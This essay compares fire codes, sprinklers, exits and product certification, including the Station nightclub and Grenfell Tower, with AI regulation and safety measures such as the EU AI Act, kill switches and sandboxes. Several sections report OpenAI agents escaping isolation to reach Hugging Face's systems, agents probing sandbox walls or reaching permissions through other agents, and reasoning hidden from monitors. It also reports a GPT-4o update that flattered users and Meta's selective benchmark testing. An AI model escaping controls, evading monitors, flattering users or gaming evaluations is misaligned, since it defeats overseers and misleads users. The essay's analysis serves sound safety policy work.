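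An AI system's class depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This resembles the use an owner declares for a building, but a building official confirms the class before anyone moves in, whereas an AI provider usually decides for itself. A provider can even conclude that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. The provider must then write down its reasons, register the system and show the reasons to the authorities if they ask. It cannot claim this exemption for a system that profiles people. Oakland had to rely on the people with the most to lose to report that the warehouse's use had changed, and the EU takes a similar risk by relying on companies that would rather avoid the high-risk class.

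The Act treats general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, separately. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by their risks and these models by their capabilities. The rules for models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document a model, give information to the companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models have further duties, including testing for large-scale risks. The Act as passed in 2024 presumes that a model belongs in this top group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Europe therefore regulates both the model and its deployment, much as American law has covered both hotels and the sofas in them.

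### Sorting by the developer's size

American state laws on frontier AI classify developers, regardless of how their models are used. California's SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, with heavier duties for those that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at about the same time, also covers large frontier developers.

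Revenue is easy to check, and a high threshold spares small companies the paperwork. These laws also apply to a model before anyone has decided how to use it, which a classification by use cannot do. But a company's revenue is only a rough guide to how dangerous its models are, and the laws don't cover the hospitals or banks that use them.

### Changing the use in a sentence

Sorting AI by use is difficult mainly because one model has thousands of uses at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, reports that more than 80 percent of deployments depend on models from three companies.

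Suppose the staff of a small firm use a general chatbot to tidy up their emails, and a manager pastes in forty CVs and asks for the best five. Sorting CVs for recruitment is one of the Commission's examples of a high-risk use. Under the Act's rule for changes of use, anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on all the duties of a provider. Lawyers could argue about whether typing a request modifies a system's purpose. If it does, the firm became the provider of a high-risk system when the manager sent the request, without a permit or an inspection, and very likely without knowing it.

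The company that made the chatbot would then have to give the firm documents and technical access, unless the company had clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, would put more of the burden on the makers of general-purpose products. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads them as creating a presumption that a broadly marketed, multi-purpose AI system has high-risk purposes unless its provider has clearly excluded them in all the relevant documents. An exclusion in the terms of service might not be enough, especially if the company's advertising mentions a high-risk use such as recruitment.

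This is close to the rule for a room with several purposes, which must meet the requirements for each. But a restaurant has two or three purposes, while a chatbot has thousands. If the provider has to meet the high-risk rules because some customers use the chatbot to sort CVs, the rules also apply when it suggests recipes, and the class no longer separates risky uses from harmless ones. If the provider instead excludes recruitment in every brochure, the manager can still paste in the CVs, just as people lived in the Ghost Ship although the lease prohibited it. The exclusion works better if the chatbot also declines to rank job applicants, because it then doesn't depend on the manager having read it.

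Turning a warehouse into a dance hall takes furniture and loudspeakers and draws a queue on the pavement, so neighbours can notice and complain. They would not see a firm giving CVs to an AI system. The system's provider may have a record of the request, which is more than the city of Oakland had about the inside of the warehouse, but the provider would have to search enormous numbers of private conversations to find it.

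### Sorting the deployment

Supporters of the fire model can reply that codes classify the chapel or nightclub built with timber, not the timber itself. On this view, a regulator should classify each AI deployment by its permissions, how far it acts without a person's approval, and who would be hurt if it went wrong.

The questions behind occupancy classes carry over to AI fairly well. A regulator would count the people a system's decisions affect instead of the people in a room. Sleeping guests and bedridden patients correspond to people who do not know that an AI made the decision, or cannot refuse or reverse it. Fuel corresponds to whatever the system's permissions allow it to damage. Autonomy is harder to match because furniture does not act on its own, but a building with no one on watch at night comes close.

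The AI Act already contains much of this list. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must weigh how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it. It must also consider how many people the harm could reach, how vulnerable they are, whether they can opt out, and how easily someone could reverse the result. But the Commission uses these criteria to amend Annex III, not to classify a particular deployment. The criteria also do not include permissions. The July amendments name agentic AI as a category of technology that testing bodies can apply to assess, but this does not affect a system's class.

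Trout and colleagues, who include insurers as well as AI researchers, come closer. They want insurers to base the price of covering an agent on its specifications and safeguards, and want the industry to develop a rating schedule for agents like the one American insurers use to score a community's fire protection. They expect records of past losses to lag behind the technology, so they would rely partly on test results. That is reasonable, but nobody will know whether such scores predict losses until there are losses to compare them with.

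Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that looks up orders and answers questions about delivery. The Act requires little beyond making sure customers know they are talking to an AI. Now suppose the shop also lets the agent issue refunds.

The agent has become more dangerous, but its class under the Act stays the same. Under the draft guidelines, as summarised on the legal commentary site Mondaq, a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III unless its intended purpose matches one of the uses listed there. Customer service is not listed, whether or not it includes refunds. The class would change if the agent began judging customers' creditworthiness to decide who may pay in instalments, because credit scoring is on the list.

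Sorting by permissions would take the agent's ability to issue refunds into account, and would also allow a limit on money similar to a building's occupant load. If the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and can refund up to $100 in each, a trick that works every time and spreads online could cost the shop $200,000 in a day. A total refund limit of $5,000 a day, enforced by the payment system, would cap the daily loss at that amount. A regulator could treat an agent below some such limit as ordinary customer service, just as the building code treats a shop with a little paint thinner as a shop.

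"Payment rights" is too broad a category. An agent that gives refunds risks the shop's money, and the shop can decide how much to risk. If the agent can also charge customers' saved cards, it also risks the money of people who never agreed to the arrangement and may not notice for weeks. The two permissions should probably be in different classes.

This approach also partly solves the problem that a single sentence can change what an AI system is used for. A customer can steer the conversation to any subject, but that should not give the agent a permission it lacks. Somebody at the shop has to connect the agent to the payment system, a deliberate act that leaves a record. A law could require an assessment at that point, as a building code does when a house becomes a care home.

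Agents can get round this by working together, since an agent without payment rights may be able to ask another that has them. The law firm Gowling WLG reads the Commission's draft guidelines as requiring a multi-agent system to be assessed from end to end, so that splitting it into modules does not avoid the high-risk class. Permissions should be treated the same way, with a regulator counting everything an agent can reach through others. If every agent in a company can message every other, all of them would then fall in the strictest class unless the company built barriers between them.

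Classes based on permissions are also only as reliable as the software that enforces those permissions. OpenAI's agents, for example, got into Hugging Face's systems without permission. Some harm also requires no permissions, since a gas company's assistant that can only talk could still tell a customer that a smell of gas is nothing to worry about. Sorting by permissions alone would put it in the same class as an assistant that gives out a library's opening hours, so a regulator would still have to ask what each one is for.

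## Exits, fire walls and sprinklers, and their counterparts in AI

Some buildings will catch fire however carefully officials classify them, so fire codes include measures for when prevention fails. Alarms warn people of a fire, and exits let them leave. Fire-resistant walls, floors and doors divide a building into compartments that contain a fire for a rated time. Sprinklers slow the fire or put it out. Companies that run AI systems have rough counterparts to all of these, including shutdown switches and isolated computers.

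### How many doors, how wide and how far apart

A means of egress is the continuous, unobstructed path from any occupied part of a building to a street or other public space. According to the International Code Council's *2021 IBC Means of Egress* (2023), a set of training slides on the American building code, designers multiply the number of people by 0.2 inches to get the total width of the doors, and by 0.3 inches for stairs. The room in the earlier example, with 2,100 square feet of floor and chairs for 300 people, therefore needs 60 inches of door width. The required width may not shrink anywhere on the way to the street, so a wide front door does not make up for a narrow passage leading to it.

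The number of exits also depends on the crowd. A room for 300 people needs at least two exits, a room for 501 to 1,000 needs at least three, and a room for more than 1,000 needs at least four. If fire blocks one exit, the others must still provide at least half of the required width. In the 300-person room, each exit must therefore be at least 30 inches wide, so two 32-inch doors would comply.

This is weaker than the NFPA committee's 1922 rule for schools, which required the other staircases to carry every pupil even if fire blocked the largest one. Applied to the 300-person room, that rule would require 60 inches at each exit. At the committee's rate of 45 people a minute for each 22 inches of stair width, 300 people would take about two and a half minutes to leave through 60 inches of door, and nearly five minutes through 30. People move faster through doors than on stairs, so both times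 are probably too high, but losing half the width still doubles the time.

The code also requires two exits to be at least half as far apart as the longest diagonal of the room, measured in a straight line. In a published interpretation, the International Code Council explains that this is meant to stop one fire from blocking both paths. A room 42 feet by 50 has a diagonal of about 65 feet, so its doors must be at least about 33 feet apart.

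People have to reach an exit before the smoke reaches them, so codes also limit how far they may have to walk. Designers measure from the most remote point to the nearest exit along the route a person would walk, including detours around tables. For places of assembly the limit is generally 200 feet, or 250 feet with sprinklers. It is 400 feet in some single-storey factories and warehouses that have sprinklers and ceilings at least 24 feet high. A dead-end corridor can usually be no longer than 20 feet, since someone walking through smoke could miss the turning and get trapped. In most buildings the route may not run through a kitchen or storeroom.

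Exit rules are looser for buildings with sprinklers throughout. Their exits need to be only a third of the diagonal apart, or about 22 feet in this room. If the building also has a voice alarm, most occupancy classes need only 0.15 inches of door width per person, or 45 inches for 300 people.

### Ninety seconds at the Station nightclub

Designers who don't want to follow such prescriptive rules can often use performance-based design instead, which means showing by calculation or test that a building meets a safety goal. For escape, the goal is an inequality:

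Time until conditions become deadly > detection time + alarm time + reaction time + movement time

Engineers add a safety margin, because every term is an estimate.

On February 20, 2003, a band's fireworks set light to plastic foam on the walls around the stage of the Station, a nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island. One hundred people died. NIST investigators studied video of the fire, rebuilt the stage area in a laboratory and simulated the rest by computer. NIST's *Key Findings and Recommendations for Improvement* gives the following times, counted from the moment the foam caught fire:

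| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 | Customers first recognised the danger |
| 30 | The band stopped playing, and most of the crowd began to leave |
| 41 | The fire alarm sounded |
| Just over 60 | Smoke appeared at the front doorway |
| Before 90 | A crush almost completely blocked the front entrance |
| About 90 | Conditions around the dance floor became deadly for anyone standing |

People took about 30 seconds to notice the fire and react, which left about 60 seconds to get out. The heat-activated alarm sounded after most people had started to move, so a quicker one would have helped little. Between 440 and 458 people were inside, according to the *Report of the Technical Investigation of The Station Nightclub Fire* (Grosshandler, Bryner and colleagues, 2005). The limit for a similar building under the model codes of the time was about 420, so overcrowding explains only a small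 part of what followed.

Between 56 and 66 percent of the crowd, or roughly 250 to 300 people, tried to leave by the front entrance. It had double doors to the street, but people could reach them only through a single inner door. At the 1922 rate for stairs, a door three feet wide lets through about 75 people a minute. Even at twice that rate, only about 150 people would have passed through before conditions became deadly, and then the crush stopped nearly everyone.

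The club had two other exits that customers could use, one beside the stage and one by the main bar. The investigators did not count a fourth door, in the kitchen, as accessible to customers. More than a third of those who escaped climbed out through windows.

In terms of the inequality, better exits shorten the movement time, and sprinklers lengthen the time until conditions become deadly. Grosshandler and colleagues tested sprinklers in their copy of the stage area. Without them, the air at head height in the middle of the room, 18 feet from where the fire began, became lethal in less than 90 seconds. With them, conditions there stayed survivable for the whole test, which lasted more than five minutes. If people again took 30 seconds to start moving, they would have had at least four and a half minutes to get out instead of less than one.

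The test was not an exact copy of the club, because a criminal investigation kept the researchers from using materials from the site and they bought similar foam instead. But a fourfold increase in the time to get out leaves plenty of room for error.

Untreated foam ignited within 15 seconds of exposure to the fireworks, while foam treated with a flame retardant did not ignite. Retardants had done little for California's sofas, where burning fabric exposed the foam to a large flame, but here the sparks fell on bare foam.

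The 2003 model codes required sprinklers in new nightclubs of this kind but exempted existing ones like the Station. NIST's *Recommendations* called for sprinklers in all new nightclubs and in existing ones licensed for more than 100 people. NIST also advised designers to assume that at least one exit, possibly the main entrance, would be unusable. It recommended that the main entrance be wide enough for two-thirds of the permitted crowd, and that a club of the Station's size or smaller be able to empty in 90 seconds. It wanted codes to stop allowing slower evacuation in buildings with sprinklers.

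The sprinkler advice was the most successful. NIST's *Summary of actions needed and/or taken on recommendations* reports that the NFPA put it into the 2006 edition of its Life Safety Code, along with rules requiring trained crowd managers and written records of exit inspections. Rhode Island banned fireworks in nightclubs and gave its fire marshal stronger powers. It also extended its sprinkler rule, but set the threshold at 150 people and allowed some exemptions.

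NIST thought the advice on exits needed substantial further research. The 2021 building code still required only half of the exit width to remain available if one exit was lost, and it allowed narrower doors and exits that were closer together in buildings with sprinklers. The extra time sprinklers give people to escape can justify that allowance, but only if the sprinklers work.

### How often sprinklers work

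Each sprinkler head has its own heat-sensitive plug, so only the heads near the fire open. NFPA Journal (2022) reports that in 77 percent of the building fires where sprinklers operated, only one head opened.

The NFPA published its latest figures in April 2024, covering American fires from 2017 to 2021. Bieber summarises them in *NFPA sprinkler statistics* for VdS, a German company that tests fire protection. Buildings with sprinklers had 11 percent of building fires but only 1 percent of the deaths. Homes with sprinklers had 0.9 deaths per 1,000 reported fires, compared with 8.3 in homes without them.

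Sprinklers probably don't account for all of this difference of nearly 90 percent. Homes that have them tend to be newer, and often have better alarms and fire doors too. On the other hand, a fire that one sprinkler puts out may not be counted in the statistics if nobody calls the fire department.

When a fire was large enough to set off the sprinklers, they operated 92 percent of the time and were effective in 97 percent of those cases, so they were effective in about 89 percent of such fires. In 61 percent of the cases where sprinklers did not operate, someone had turned the system off. When they operated but did not control the fire, it was usually because the water had not reached it. Bieber also warns that a change of use can defeat a working system, for example when a hotel starts keeping foam mattresses in a storeroom designed for chairs.

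Even a working sprinkler cannot save everyone. According to NFPA Journal (2024), 76 percent of deaths in buildings with sprinklers came from fires that never spread beyond the room or object where they began. Someone whose clothes are on fire may die before the sprinkler opens, and someone who cannot move may die in a fire that the sprinkler has under control. Sprinklers mainly protect people in the rest of the building.

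Fire-resistant walls and doors protect the same people without needing water. In American hospitals and nursing homes, where room doors often have to resist fire, sprinklers raise the share of fires that stay in one room by only 8 percentage points, compared with up to 57 points in other kinds of building. The doors seem to keep many fires in one room even without sprinklers. They also help patients who cannot use the stairs, because staff can wheel them behind the next fire door on the same floor.

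Germany relies heavily on compartments, and few of its hospitals have sprinklers. One reason is that its drinking-water rules treat water in sprinkler pipes as a health hazard, so owners have to install separate tanks and pumps. Bieber thinks Germany has neglected sprinklers and should use them alongside compartments.

### Who has to get out, and from what

Exits let a building's occupants get away from a fire. The nearest equivalent to an occupant of an AI system is someone who depends on it, and their exit is the ability to work without it. For example, if a hospital uses a model to decide which patients to see first, and the model starts ranking heart attacks below sprained ankles, the staff have to stop using it and still treat everyone in the waiting room.

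A hospital can calculate the width of this exit. Suppose ten patients arrive every hour and a nurse needs ten minutes to assess each one by hand. One nurse can assess six patients an hour, so the hospital needs two nurses who are free to do it and remember how. With only one, the queue grows by four patients an hour, however quickly someone switches the model off. The path also has to be clear. If the nurses can open patients' records only through the AI system, switching it off locks them out. Staff would find such problems through regular practice, as they would find a locked door during a fire drill.

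The rule about keeping exits apart applies well to AI. A hospital might keep a second AI system as a backup, but if both run on the same model, one fault or outage could disable both. A hospital could easily make this mistake by accident, since three companies supply the models behind most AI agents. Trained nurses are a better backup because they fail for different reasons.

A hospital could also be tempted to make the trade that NIST objected to in nightclubs, and employ fewer nurses because it monitors the model so well. That might work for years, but when the monitoring missed something, the hospital would have too few people to take over.

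Some people cannot opt out of an AI system, such as patients whose hospital uses one to sort the queue or loan applicants whose bank uses one to assess them. Like patients who cannot leave their beds during a fire, they need protection where they are. For example, a person could be available to review the system's decision before it does much harm.

An AI system's failure can also harm neighbours who have never used it. People next door to a burning house can see the smoke, but a company may not notice an AI agent in its computers unless somebody warns it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues that the law should require developers to notify another organisation promptly and in writing if a model gets past that organisation's security without permission during development or testing and reaches protected systems or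 confidential information.

### Stopping an AI system in time

The escape inequality also works for AI, with different terms:

Time until serious harm > time to notice + time to decide + time to halt

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that can stop the output of the company's research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers models in training and evaluation. If it fails, model output stops, much as a fire door held open by an electromagnet swings shut when the power goes off.

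Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the AI system can do in that time. The online shop's customer-service agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and can refund up to $100 in each. Conversations arrive every 43 seconds on average, so with a switch as fast as OpenAI's, the shop would usually lose one refund at most between deciding to halt the agent and halting it. But without a daily limit on refunds, a trick that nobody noticed for a day could cost the shop $200,000. For this agent, noticing the problem matters far more than halting quickly. A large group of agents that write and run their own programs could do much more damage in 35 seconds.

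OpenAI has also been weak at detecting problems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads" before the attack on Hugging Face. This was like fitting sprinklers only in the rooms where the owner expected a fire. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. According to Lehane, the company monitors everything its model Astra does in a task, including the reasoning the model writes out. This monitoring is still limited because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

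The decision to halt a system can also take a long time. An operator who halts one by mistake interrupts useful work and may have to explain why, so operators are tempted to wait for more evidence. A sprinkler avoids this delay because heat opens it without anyone's decision. The closest equivalent in the shop would be a limit of $5,000 a day on refunds, which the payment system would enforce whether or not anyone had noticed a problem. Automatic halts can work the same way, though with some false alarms. Sprinklers rarely go off by mistake because they take a lot of heat to open, whereas the signs of a misbehaving agent are often ambiguous.

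Halting an AI system does not undo what it has already done, so operators also need rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of the model or a saved copy of the data. The shop can go back to last month's version of its agent if it kept a copy or its supplier still offers that version. It can restore last night's order records, but will then have to re-enter today's orders. It probably cannot recover refunds that customers have already spent, and the hospital cannot undo a patient's hours of waiting. Where rollback will not work, limits on permissions matter more, because they determine how much harm an AI system can do before someone stops it.

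These limits are the AI equivalent of compartments. If an agent can read orders but not payment records, a mistake with the orders doesn't spread to the payment records. Developers can go further and run a model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to connect only to what its operators allow. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, describes a different main protection for each stage of a model's life. The company isolates models during research, tests them and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds safeguards against misuse at public release.

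### Can many partial measures add up to safety?

OpenAI calls this approach "defense in depth", and Jason Crawford thinks the history of fire supports it. His essay for The Roots of Progress describes how dozens of improvements together brought fire under control. None would have been enough alone. Steam pumps threw more water than men could, and hydrants supplied it. Professional fire brigades replaced volunteers who sometimes fought each other at the scene. The telegraph and telephone carried alarms faster than a watchman could run. Electric light replaced candles and gas lamps once insurers and testing laboratories had made wiring safer. Builders changed their materials, and codes required better exits.

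Crawford expects AI safety to come as fire safety did, gradually and from many overlapping measures. He therefore criticises people in AI safety who dismiss any proposal that would not work against the most powerful AI imaginable, and argues that every measure that adds some security is worth having.

Crawford also reports the objection to this view that half-measures can give people a false sense of security, because weaknesses often stay hidden until a disaster exposes them. With very capable AI, the disaster might be so severe that nobody could learn from it and try again. He accepts this as a good reason for caution, but still finds all-or-nothing thinking counterproductive.

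The Winecoff Hotel in Atlanta advertised itself as "absolutely fireproof", as a reader recalled in a comment on the essay at The Roots of Progress. In 1946 it had the deadliest hotel fire in American history. The structure resisted the fire, but the hotel had only one staircase and no sprinklers. Its owners had treated one good measure as a substitute for the others. Partial measures add up only if people do not remove one each time they install another. The building code also substitutes one measure for another, though more cautiously, when it allows narrower doors in buildings with sprinklers.

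Safeguards also have to fail independently. Suppose an AI system has three safeguards, each of which stops nine out of ten harmful actions. If they fail independently, only one harmful action in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same model to recognise harmful actions, an action that one misses may get past the others too, and the real figure could be closer to one in ten. Buildings have the same problem, since an owner who turns off the sprinklers may well chain the exits too.

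Another reader pointed out that new dangers used to be slow and local at first, while the effects of AI can be global immediately. A city could lose a theatre to fire, find out why and change its rules before most other theatres burned. If a model that thousands of companies use has a flaw, they may all discover it on the same day.

### Fire does not look for the gap in a wall

The most serious difference between fire and AI is that an AI agent can search for gaps in a wall and try something else if the wall holds. Fire spreads wherever heat and fuel allow, and it gets through gaps such as a badly sealed hole around a pipe without searching for them or adapting when a wall holds.

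The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 got past controls meant to isolate them, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to test their abilities fully.

Suppose each attempt to get through a software wall has one chance in a hundred of working. Against a single attempt, this wall is more reliable than most sprinkler systems. But an agent that makes 500 independent attempts has more than a 99 percent chance of getting through. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent may learn from its failures, which raises its chances, or repeat the same useless idea, which lowers them. The strength of the wall therefore depends on how persistent and skilled the agent is, so a sandbox that was good enough for last year's model may not hold this year's.

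Arson is the closest thing in fire safety to an adversary working against the safeguards. An arsonist can pour petrol on the only staircase or shut off the sprinklers first. Fire codes help against arson, because a second staircase is useful whoever lit the fire, but they mostly assume that nobody is trying to defeat them. Crawford notes that arson now causes more fires than electronics or appliances do. Testing and standards made appliances safer but could do little about arsonists.

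One reader of Crawford's essay suggested concentrating on the walls. The reader argued that making AI safe in general might be impossible, but that building a computer system no AI could break into seems a much narrower problem, and that methods for proving software has no errors already exist, though they are still impractical. This is worth pursuing because it would make sandboxes much stronger. But a proof covers only the software and the assumptions that went into it. A useful agent usually also needs some permitted way to affect the outside world, such as sending messages to people, and a person can be persuaded to do what the software would not allow.

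For the shop's refund agent, partial measures add up much as Crawford expects. A daily limit in the payment system caps the loss, the shop can see the next morning what went wrong, and a mistake costs money that the shop can afford to lose. The objection is stronger for agents that can find flaws their operators don't know about. A year without an escape would be weak evidence that such an agent's sandbox was secure, because an insecure sandbox could have the same record if no agent had tried hard to get out.

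## Product tests and certificates, and why AI is harder to test

A fire door can hang in a corridor for thirty years without being exposed to a fire, so its owner learns little from its record about whether it works. The same is true for the operator of a sandbox that no AI agent has attacked. Fire safety testers avoid this problem by burning samples, and a product that passes gets a certificate that helps to sell it.

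### An hour in the furnace

To find out how long a wall can hold back fire, a laboratory builds a piece of it about three metres square and uses it as one side of a furnace. Technicians light the burners and raise the temperature along a fixed curve. The international version of the curve is

T = 20 + 345 log₁₀(8t + 1)

where T is the temperature in °C and t is the number of minutes since the start.

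| Minutes | Furnace temperature (°C) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 576 |
| 30 | 842 |
| 60 | 945 |
| 120 | 1,049 |

American laboratories use a slightly different curve, which stays within about 40 degrees of this one at each of these times. The wall fails when it collapses under its load or lets through flames or gas hot enough to light a cotton pad. It also fails when its far side heats up by an average of 140 °C, or by 180 °C at any one point, because boxes stacked against it might then catch fire. A wall that fails after 71 minutes gets a one-hour rating.

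A one-hour wall may last all night in one real fire and forty minutes in another, because real fires don't follow the curve. A room full of foam furniture, for example, can heat up faster than the curve and then cool as the fuel runs out. The rating still lets builders compare walls fairly, since every wall is tested under the same furnace conditions. It applies only to the construction that the laboratory burned, down to the thickness of the boards and the spacing of the screws. If an electrician later cuts a hole for a cable and leaves it unsealed, the rating no longer applies to the wall.

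Other tests measure whether a material feeds a fire, not whether it holds one back. A thin steel sheet adds no fuel, but its far side would overheat in the furnace within minutes. A thick timber beam burns but can carry its load for an hour.

Europe's main test of this second kind, the single burning item test, places the product beside a gas burner and measures the heat and smoke it gives off. The laboratory tests at least three specimens and averages the results. If the average is too high, it may test two more, discard the highest and lowest of the five results, and average the other three. Suppose the limit is 120 and the first three specimens score 90, 110 and 190. Their average is 130, which is above the limit. If two more specimens score 100 and 115, the laboratory discards the 90 and the 190, and the product passes with an average of 108. The rule protects a manufacturer from one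 unusual result, but it can also discard the only sign that the product sometimes burns badly.

### From a test to a sale

In the United States, a laboratory that is satisfied with a product publishes a listing, an entry that names the product, its maker and the standard it met. The maker may then put the laboratory's label on the product. Inspectors from the laboratory visit the factory, usually without warning, to check that the doors made there match the one the laboratory burned in its test. If the doors don't match, the maker can lose the right to use the label.

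No general law forbids making an unlisted door, but it is hard to sell one for a building whose code requires a listing. The same is true of smoke alarms. According to *Working for a Safer World, Building on 120 Years of Progress* (2023), by UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), building codes in nearly every state require alarms certified to UL 217, a standard first published in 1976. ULSE is the nonprofit that now writes the standards of Underwriters Laboratories, which began as a testing laboratory for insurers. A separate company, UL Solutions, tests products for a fee.

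Britain relied more on certificates from private or semi-private bodies, such as the British Board of Agrément (BBA). A manufacturer would give the certificate to an architect, who would take it as evidence that the product met the building rules. By the 2010s certificates had become "a powerful marketing tool", according to the public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire.

### Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of flats in west London. On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire on the fourth floor spread to cladding added in a recent refurbishment, and 72 people died. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), the flames spread so fast mainly because of the outer panels. Each was a 3-millimetre sheet of polyethylene between two half-millimetre sheets of aluminium. A square metre held nearly three kilograms of plastic, which gives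 off about as much heat when burned as three and a half litres of petrol. Foam insulation behind the panels made the fire worse.

The inquiry asked how these products had reached the building despite so many tests and certificates. It found failures at three manufacturers and at the organisations that tested and certified their products.

Celotex made most of the insulation on the tower. One way to justify combustible insulation on a tall building was to pass a large-scale test of the whole wall. The laboratory, the Building Research Establishment, builds a wall more than eight metres high, lights a stack of timber at its foot to imitate flames coming out of a window, and measures how the heat climbs. Celotex's first wall failed in early 2014. Its second passed that May, after the company added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards at critical positions. Neither the laboratory's report nor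 Celotex's brochures mentioned the boards. The inquiry found that the laboratory had been complicit.

Kingspan made a rival foam, K15, which builders used on many tall buildings but very little on Grenfell Tower. A wall containing K15 passed the same kind of test in 2005. Kingspan changed the product in 2006, and walls containing the new version did very badly in tests in 2007 and 2008. The company kept using the 2005 result to sell K15 and did not withdraw that test report until 2020. It also presented K15 as suitable for tall buildings in general, although the test result applies only to the particular wall tested. The inquiry thought that Kingspan's success in selling K15 this way encouraged other insulation makers to behave unethically.

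Arconic, which made the outer panels, had the clearest warning. Fabricators either riveted its panels flat to a building or folded them into shallow trays, called cassettes, that hang on hidden rails. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms on the same day. The riveted panel earned class B, a good result, but the cassette burned so badly that the laboratory had to stop the test early. Arconic did not give the cassette result to the BBA, which issued a certificate for the panels in January 2008. In April 2014 Arconic sent that certificate to the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower, where the panels were cassettes.

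In July 2006 Arconic's British sales representative, Colin Southgate, wrote to senior colleagues that the company was giving customers certificates that did not apply to the products they were buying, to see if that would keep them happy. Arconic also relied on an older test of a panel with a different core and different coatings. Three of its current or former employees later refused to give evidence to the inquiry, citing a French law against supplying commercial information to foreign proceedings. Investigators got many of the company's documents only because the police had obtained them for a criminal case.

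The BBA depended on fees from the manufacturers whose products it certified. The inquiry found that the BBA's need to attract and keep those customers conflicted with the rigour that readers of its certificates expected. The BBA also relied on manufacturers to hand over their test results, so a company could leave out a bad one.

### Denials and reforms

Arconic's French subsidiary, which sold the panels, denied that it had concealed information or misled anyone, and said the product was legal to sell in Britain. Kingspan admitted "wholly unacceptable" failings in part of its British business but pointed out that the inquiry had not found that these failings caused the fire. Celotex said that independent tests after 2017 showed that the wall in its brochures, without the extra boards, met the safety criteria.

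If Celotex is right, its product could have passed an honest test. That would not have helped the people in the tower, because the wall in the brochures, unlike the tower's, had non-combustible outer panels. In July 2017 the government tested a wall with polyethylene-cored panels over similar foam, and the laboratory stopped the test and put out the fire after less than nine minutes.

On September 30, 2026, the police announced that they had asked prosecutors to consider charges over the Grenfell fire, including corporate manslaughter and fraud (Reuters, *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire*, 2026). The files cover 20 companies and 54 people (Hits Radio, *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people*). Prosecutors have promised decisions before the tenth anniversary of the fire in June 2027.

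Britain banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new high-rise homes in 2018 and set up a national regulator for construction products in 2021. The housing ministry (MHCLG) admitted in February 2026 that this had not been enough. Its *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) estimates that the product regulations cover only about 37 percent of the market, and the regulator cannot act on the rest even when it knows of a problem.

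The ministry's plan would address most of what went wrong with the three products. Manufacturers would have to disclose when they have run tests for a certificate and share anything that might affect its validity. These duties would cover both Arconic's cassette result and Kingspan's change to K15. The regulator could order the release of test results for any product. Breaches could lead to unlimited fines or prison. Manufacturers of products outside the existing standards would have to meet a general safety requirement by assessing and controlling the risks of foreseeable uses.

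The plan does less about fees. Every testing and certifying body would need a licence and would have a legal duty to act in the public interest, and the government would build some testing capacity of its own. The inquiry had wanted the new construction regulator to issue certificates itself. The government refused in 2025 because it thought this would give the regulator a conflict of interest too. The objection has some merit, since a regulator that had certified a bad product would be slow to condemn it. But a licensed private body would still have a reason to please the companies that pay it.

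An idea from another part of the same reforms might help. Some builders can choose which approved body checks their work. Jessica Tresham, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that an independent panel recommended in May 2026 that clients should lose this choice, and that an independent system should allocate checkers according to risk, competence and capacity. The government agrees with the panel's principles. Allocating laboratories in the same way would let manufacturers keep paying for tests but prevent them from rewarding a lenient laboratory with more work.

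These reforms are slow. MHCLG aimed to introduce the general safety requirement by the end of 2026 and bring it into force in late 2027. The single construction regulator that the inquiry called for will not begin work before 2028, eleven years after the fire.

### How the same failures happen with AI

Each of these failures has a close relative in the testing of AI models, and it doesn't always take dishonesty to produce one.

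The wall Celotex tested differed from the one it sold. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. It came second. When the version Meta had released joined the ranking, it came around thirtieth. Meta had labelled its entry as experimental, so it hid less than Celotex did, and a popularity ranking is not a safety test. A difference between what is tested and what is used could matter more for the online shop's customer-service agent. If an evaluator tests the agent without connecting it to the payment system, even a perfect score won't show how it handles refunds.

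Kingspan changed its product after the test once in a decade, but AI companies change theirs constantly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with nearly anything. A deployment can also change while the model stays the same, for example when the shop rewrites its instructions or connects a new tool.

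Undisclosed results are hard to detect from outside because a developer can run a test many times and publish only one result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis. Reporting only the best score exaggerates a model's quality, whatever the developer intends. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will typically be about two standard deviations above their true quality.

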